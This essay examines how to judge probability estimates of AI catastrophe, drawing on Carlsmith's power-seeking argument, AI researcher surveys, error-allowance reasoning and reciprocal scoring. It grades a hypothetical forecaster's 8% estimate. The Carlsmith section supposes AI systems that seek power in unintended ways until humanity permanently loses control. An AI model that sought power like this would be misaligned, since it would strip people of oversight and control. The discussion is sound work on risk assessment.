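Scott Alexander's blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) argues that forecasters should still give numbers for rare or unprecedented events, even if a record can't validate an estimate such as Rao's 8%. His first reason is that numbers are clearer than words. A team of engineers might say that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050, but people are also very unlikely to reach Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then. The same words cover very different probabilities. Saying "5%" avoids the confusion, and everyone accepts that the engineers may express an opinion of some kind.

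Alexander also answers the complaint that a precise number implies a lot of knowledge. We should give heads a 50% chance if we know that a coin is fair, or if we know that it is biased but not which way. The number describes how likely each outcome is, and we can ask separately how much evidence supports it. So two forecasters who both say 8% may deserve very different amounts of trust.

Alexander's strongest argument concerns the forecasting group Samotsvety. Suppose the group gives a 17% chance to the impeachment of a president. About 17% of the events it gives that chance happen, and an oil trader who used its numbers would make better decisions than one who guessed. If someone still insists that 17% isn't really a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and keep using it in the same way.

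Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects that a forecasting track record doesn't help with AI extinction. Samotsvety's 17% is useful because the group has given 17% to many other events, but nobody has a similar record on unprecedented events. The paper argues that people who use an extinction estimate as a serious input to policy should hold it to the standards that policy requires, and that they should stop using it to calculate the expected value of policies if it is only a rough way of talking.

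This is a good objection to the argument from Samotsvety, which justifies a probability by the forecasters' track record. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars or impeachment. His arguments about communication don't depend on a track record, but they show only that Rao is entitled to say 8%, not that anyone else should believe it.

The Cosmos Institute also suggests that governments can manage without such numbers, since they fund preparations for pandemics without agreeing on how likely the next one is. But an official deciding how much to spend still has to judge whether the risk is large enough to justify the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar judgement when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on their essay, Englander replied that uncertainty applies in both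 directions. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident about what would raise it.

Stating a number also lets other people check whether someone's views are consistent. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor with an example of two people estimating existential risk from AI. The first puts the risk at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. The second puts the risk at 10% and the chance of the attack at 80%, and would raise the risk only to 10.2%.

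Hickman uses the example to show how numbers make people's expectations clear, but they also expose a mistake. If there is a 1% chance of an attack, and an attack would raise the risk to one in a thousand, the overall risk is already at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. To be consistent, the sceptic must either raise that estimate or accept that an attack would increase the risk to no more than one in 10,000. Nobody could have spotted the problem if the sceptic had said "extremely unlikely" before the attack and "very unlikely" after it.

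## Grading estimates of AI catastrophe by their method

Rao estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by multiplying the conditional probabilities of a series of steps. Others have surveyed experts, built computer models or relied on a specialist's judgement, and Freitas-Groff averaged figures from several reference classes. An assessor can ask four questions about any of these methods. What is the narrowest type of reasoning that includes the method and has produced forecasts with known outcomes? How accurate were those forecasts? How does AI catastrophe differ from the cases they covered? Would choosing another reasonable type change the grade?

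### Old predictions about AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, made an early attempt to assess AI predictions by their method. They had a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. They distinguished six methods:

- causal models, which work out a result from its causes, as physics does;
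- non-causal models, which extend a trend without explaining it;
- the outside view, which relies on similar past cases;
- philosophical arguments;
- expert authority;
- non-expert authority.

Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no special skill at predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

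That comparison rested on a sorting mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column for the method behind each prediction. The label "expert authority" in that column covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on expert opinion, so an AI researcher who gave arguments counted as a non-expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups.

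Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among researchers working specifically on human-level AI, 54% of predictions put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Expertise had seemed to make no difference in these data only because the predictions had been grouped into the wrong types.

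Neither way of sorting measures accuracy. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction with an earlier date was wrong, whatever its method. The work's summary of psychological research on expert performance is more useful. Experts tend to do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and on problems they can break into parts. People who predict an AI catastrophe get no feedback on the prediction itself, but they can break it into parts and practise on related questions.

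### Multiplying conditional steps

The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith gave each premise of the argument a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true.

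| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
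| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all the premises, and by May 2022 his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Carlsmith warns that the number of premises can affect the final estimate. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra one lowers the product. Someone who never goes above 80% can reach at most 26% with six premises and 51% with three. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and got almost the same result, though he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

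Without a scored collection of six-step arguments about new technology, an assessor has to use a broader type, and two reasonable choices lead to opposite grades. One is "detailed stories about the future", which usually turn out to be false. Carlsmith himself suspects that visions of the future "of this type" are generally wrong, and his qualification, "whatever that is", raises the generality problem. The other is "breaking a hard question into parts", which Armstrong and Sotala recommend and some of the best AI forecasting systems do.

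An estimate of 5% already implies that a detailed story is probably false, which weakens the worry about such stories. To argue for a lower figure, a critic would have to show that stories given a 5% estimate come true much less often than one time in twenty.

An assessor can learn more by grading the premises separately. Forecasting records are mainly relevant to the first premise, and they suggest that people tend to underestimate how fast AI will progress. But even if the first two premises were certain, the probabilities of the other four would multiply to only about 10%. Those four concern how hard it is to make AI safe, how much damage it would do, whether people could stop it, and how bad the result would be. The last is partly a value judgement, so no outcome could settle it.

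When Carlsmith entered low and high probabilities for the premises, the resulting probability of catastrophe ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. Lyons counts mood as a parameter of the process, so on that view the estimates Carlsmith made in different moods might come from different types of process.

### Quantitative models

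*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive computer model. Users can enter their own probabilities or use those of the AI safety researchers whom Open Philanthropy asked to review Carlsmith's report. The median reviewer's figures imply a 9.15% chance of catastrophe. The article also fits a curve to the reviewers' answers, which implies that about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17%. A few reviewers have no figure because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the problem.

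Users can also include broader considerations, such as analogies with earlier technologies, and decide how much weight to give them. Suppose the premises imply 9% and the broader considerations imply 1%. A simple weighted average is 7% if the premises count three times as much, and 3% if they count a third as much. The computer calculates both averages correctly, and the difference between them comes from the weights the user chose.

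"Using a formal model" is a type of process with a good record. Armstrong and Sotala cite research in which simple models often outperformed experts, even when the experts had supplied the criteria. The researchers knew the outcomes, so they could compare the two. This model combines opinions that nobody has scored, so "combining unscored opinions" describes it better. That type has no comparable record.

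The article cites a success from another field, in which a model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on what to do with oil platforms off the Californian coast after decades of deadlock. This is evidence that a model can help people find where they disagree and reach a decision, but not that a probability calculated this way is accurate.

### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, put the risk of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. When respondents were asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI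 Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

Unlike Carlsmith's argument, the survey includes checkable predictions, because respondents also estimated when AI would reach various milestones. They gave even odds that within 27 years AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that by October 2026, three years after the survey, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, apparently including a Millennium Prize problem. Reaching one milestone early fits the wider pattern of people underestimating AI, though it doesn't refute an estimate of even odds. Predicting what AI can do, as the survey's milestones require, is also a different task from predicting whether people will keep control of it.

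The answers also depended heavily on the wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116, although occupations consist largely of tasks. The way Grace and colleagues asked for dates also made a difference. On the question about tasks, respondents who had to name the year by which the chance would reach 50% gave answers that implied a wait of 17 years. Those who had to give probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied a wait of 34 years.

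The questions about extinction had a similar problem. Respondents gave higher probabilities when the question specified that people had been unable to control AI, even though the general question already included that case. Grace and colleagues often gave different wordings to different random groups, so individual respondents didn't necessarily contradict themselves. But "surveying AI researchers" is still too broad a type, because each wording is part of the process, and when two wordings produce different answers to the same question, the answers can't both be right.

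The choice of respondents also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a nearly identical question put to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. The average answer before the event was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, so this is a different type of survey despite the similar question.

People who worry about AI can still forecast its progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a group in which three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The group's median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research skills in 2025 were mostly accurate. An assessor could therefore grade surveys poorly because they expected slow progress in mathematics, or well because of Epoch AI's results. Neither the mathematics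 forecast nor the benchmark forecasts test a prediction about losing control of AI.

These grades should become more informative if researchers repeat the same questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the survey ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Repeated surveys can build a track record for nearly the same process, at least on milestones that arrive within a few years.

### Specialists' personal judgements

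Some of the most widely reported warnings come from individual specialists. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible and catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at more than 10%, according to *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* in Tom's Hardware.

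Christiano's statement has no probability or deadline, so nobody could score it. One reader might take "meaningful" to mean 2% and another 40%. Hubinger's has a deadline but gives only a lower limit on the probability, which 11% and 60% both satisfy. If humanity survives the ten years, a forecast of 11% will have a Brier score of about 0.01, and a forecast of 60% will have one of 0.36.

The narrowest useful type would be the same specialist's earlier predictions about AI. An assessor would need a complete list of them, because critics and admirers remember different examples. "AI experts predicting AI progress" is a broader type, but it includes predictions whose outcomes are known. These experts have done better than superforecasters, though they too underestimated the pace of progress. The grade is worse under the type "unexplained expert judgement without feedback". Armstrong's *The errors,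 insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* summarises a later study of five well-known cases, which found that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than their judgement.

Staff at AI companies may know things that outsiders don't, for example from testing models before release. An evidentialist would count this in favour of their estimates. A reliabilist would also want to know how accurate forecasts by people with such access have been.

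A specialist who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.1% is unlikely to make headlines. By contrast, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* covered Hubinger's estimate after a colleague resigned over similar concerns. A reader who averages the figures in the news is therefore using a different process from someone who surveys all specialists, and probably a less reliable one.

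### The chance that an argument is wrong

All these methods can go wrong in ways that their users don't notice. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for this. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument behind an estimate is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

The argument gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. To find the overall probability, we also need to know how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely a catastrophe would be in that case.

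Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, we think the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to the overall risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

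Ord and colleagues apply this to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One argument, which took about 30 steps, gave a risk of less than two in a billion per year from a particular process. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to rule out.

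To estimate P(not *A*), we have to decide which other arguments this one resembles. Ord and colleagues collected error rates from several fields. The table shows the overall risk each rate would imply for the one-in-a-billion report, assuming the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand whenever the argument is flawed.

| Type of work | Error rate | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, by actual retractions | 0.0063% | 1 in 16 million |
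| Biomedical papers, if all journals faced the scrutiny that top ones do | 0.1% to 1% | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Drug doses in hospitals | 1% to 2% | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000 |
| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | 11% | 1 in 9,000 |
| Spreadsheets | 88% | 1 in 1,100 |

The highest risk is about 14,000 times the lowest. This is the generality problem applied to arguments, because a collider report contains physics, statistics and perhaps a spreadsheet, and so resembles several of these types. P(*X* | not *A*) also depends on the kind of error, since a rounding mistake may leave the conclusion almost unchanged, while a mistaken theory could undermine it completely.

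Allowing for error affects Rao's estimate differently because that estimate is much higher. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Rao's argument is seriously flawed. If the risk in that case is 1%, the overall estimate falls from 8% to 5.9%. If it is 20%, the overall estimate rises to 11.6%. The possibility that Rao is wrong is therefore a reason to choose a lower figure only if we have some other reason to think the risk is low.

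A very low estimate is harder to defend. Suppose a sceptic argues that the risk is one in a million, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand. The sceptic could reply that 1% is too high even if the argument fails, but would need a separate argument for that. Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments, since it is less likely that all of them are wrong. Three arguments that all assume people will notice dangerous behaviour in time are not independent, because they could all fail if that assumption is false.

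### Consistency between forecasts

An assessor can check a forecaster's estimates for contradictions without waiting for an outcome. If a forecaster gives a 3% chance to human extinction caused by AI but only a 2% chance to human extinction from any cause, at least one figure must be wrong, because extinction from any cause includes extinction caused by AI.

Changing both figures to 2.5% would improve the forecaster's total Brier score whatever happens.

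| Outcome | Total score with 3% and 2% | Total score with 2.5% for both |
|---|---|---|
| No extinction | 0.00130 | 0.00125 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 1.90130 | 1.90125 |
| Extinction from another cause | 0.96130 | 0.95125 |

The improvement is small, but it is guaranteed, and the guarantee comes from logic and arithmetic rather than a track record.

Consistency can also be a sign of skill. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tested AI forecasters on sets of related questions and compared their consistency with their Brier scores. Some consistency measures correlated strongly with accuracy, including two based on conditional questions. These checks suit Rao's method, which relies on conditional probabilities.

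An assessor who uses consistency in this way still relies on evidence of reliability from other cases. The correlation came from AI systems answering other questions, and someone has to judge whether it would hold for Rao's forecast of a catastrophe. Consistent estimates can also be much too high or too low. If Rao changed the first step from 0.8 to 0.08, the product would fall to 0.5%, and the new figures would be just as consistent as the old ones.

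### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used, works only if forecasters expect one another to aim for accuracy, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from future pandemics. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful research. Once they agree on any of these, nobody gains by changing. But if everyone knows that one of them, Anna, always works hard, and believes that hard work leads to the same answer, the others have to do the research too.

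Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions about topics such as the weather, oil prices and Covid-19 cases at the end of June 2021. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first group could win prizes for predicting the outcomes, the second for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win only by chance. The table shows each group's typical error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

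| How people could win a prize | Median error |
|---|---|
| By predicting the outcome | −0.53 |
| By matching the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| By chance | −0.34 |

Matching the panel worked almost exactly as well as predicting the outcome. It did slightly worse on a second measure that also accounted for people's stated uncertainty. The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can encourage careful work, but the questions resolved within four weeks, and the panel had an excellent record on questions of that kind.

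The method would work less well for AI catastrophe, because careful people have not converged on one answer. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. If answers are scored by how closely they match a panel's median, the choice of panel largely determines which answer scores better.

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using information that others lack. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they know. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that nobody finds it. This doesn't help when the information is confidential. An employee who had seen worrying behaviour in an unreleased AI system would score best by ignoring it when predicting what outsiders will say.

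These predictions are also easy to misread. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been rapid. The institute first reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after criticism. An expert could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of the panel to disagree.

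A good reciprocal score therefore shows that someone understands how a particular group thinks. It is evidence that the person is close to the truth only if the group is reliable.

### A profile of Rao's forecast

None of these checks identifies the one relevant type for Rao's 8% estimate. An assessor could instead report the grades under several types and see what they have in common. Suppose the assessor sorts Rao's 400 scored forecasts by method as well as by subject. Rao multiplied conditional probabilities in 40 of them and revised the original estimate after criticism in 60.

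| Type | Forecasts | Average Brier score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 300 | 0.15 | Better than always saying 50% |
| AI progress, whole record | 75 | 0.28 | Worse than always saying 50% |
| AI progress, recent | 35 | 0.20 | Better than always saying 50% |
| Rare events | 25 | 0.04 | No better than calling them all impossible |
| Multiplying conditional steps | 40 | 0.14 | Better than always saying 50% |
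| Revising after criticism | 60 | 0.17, down from 0.20 | Revisions helped |
| Rare disasters caused by AI | 0 | None | None |

A profile supports a verdict if the verdict holds under every reasonable and relevant type. A reasonable type should describe how Rao actually reasoned or what the forecast was about, and it should have enough resolved cases to make luck an unlikely explanation. The assessor should also choose it before seeing the score. With this rule, people no longer have to agree on a single type, and often a disagreement won't affect the verdict. They can still disagree about which types are reasonable, so the rule doesn't solve the generality problem.

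The assessor would also have to check whether AI catastrophe differs from the resolved cases in a way that could reverse the grade. The scores in the table might all be excellent but come only from questions about ordinary events over the next few years. The profile would then be evidence that Rao forecasts such events well, but an official would need a further reason to trust Rao's forecasts that run to 2100.

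The profile doesn't currently support calling the 8% reliable, because the grades for AI progress conflict, the grade for rare events is unimpressive, and the type closest to the forecast has no grade. It doesn't support calling the 8% unreliable either, because the recent AI forecasts and those reached by multiplying steps are fairly good.

An official can still conclude that Rao was right to raise the estimate above 5%. Rao's revisions after criticism have usually helped, and team discussion improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. The four steps also leave out other routes to catastrophe, which is a logical reason to go above 5%. But nothing in the profile shows that the estimate should have risen to 8% rather than 6% or 15%.
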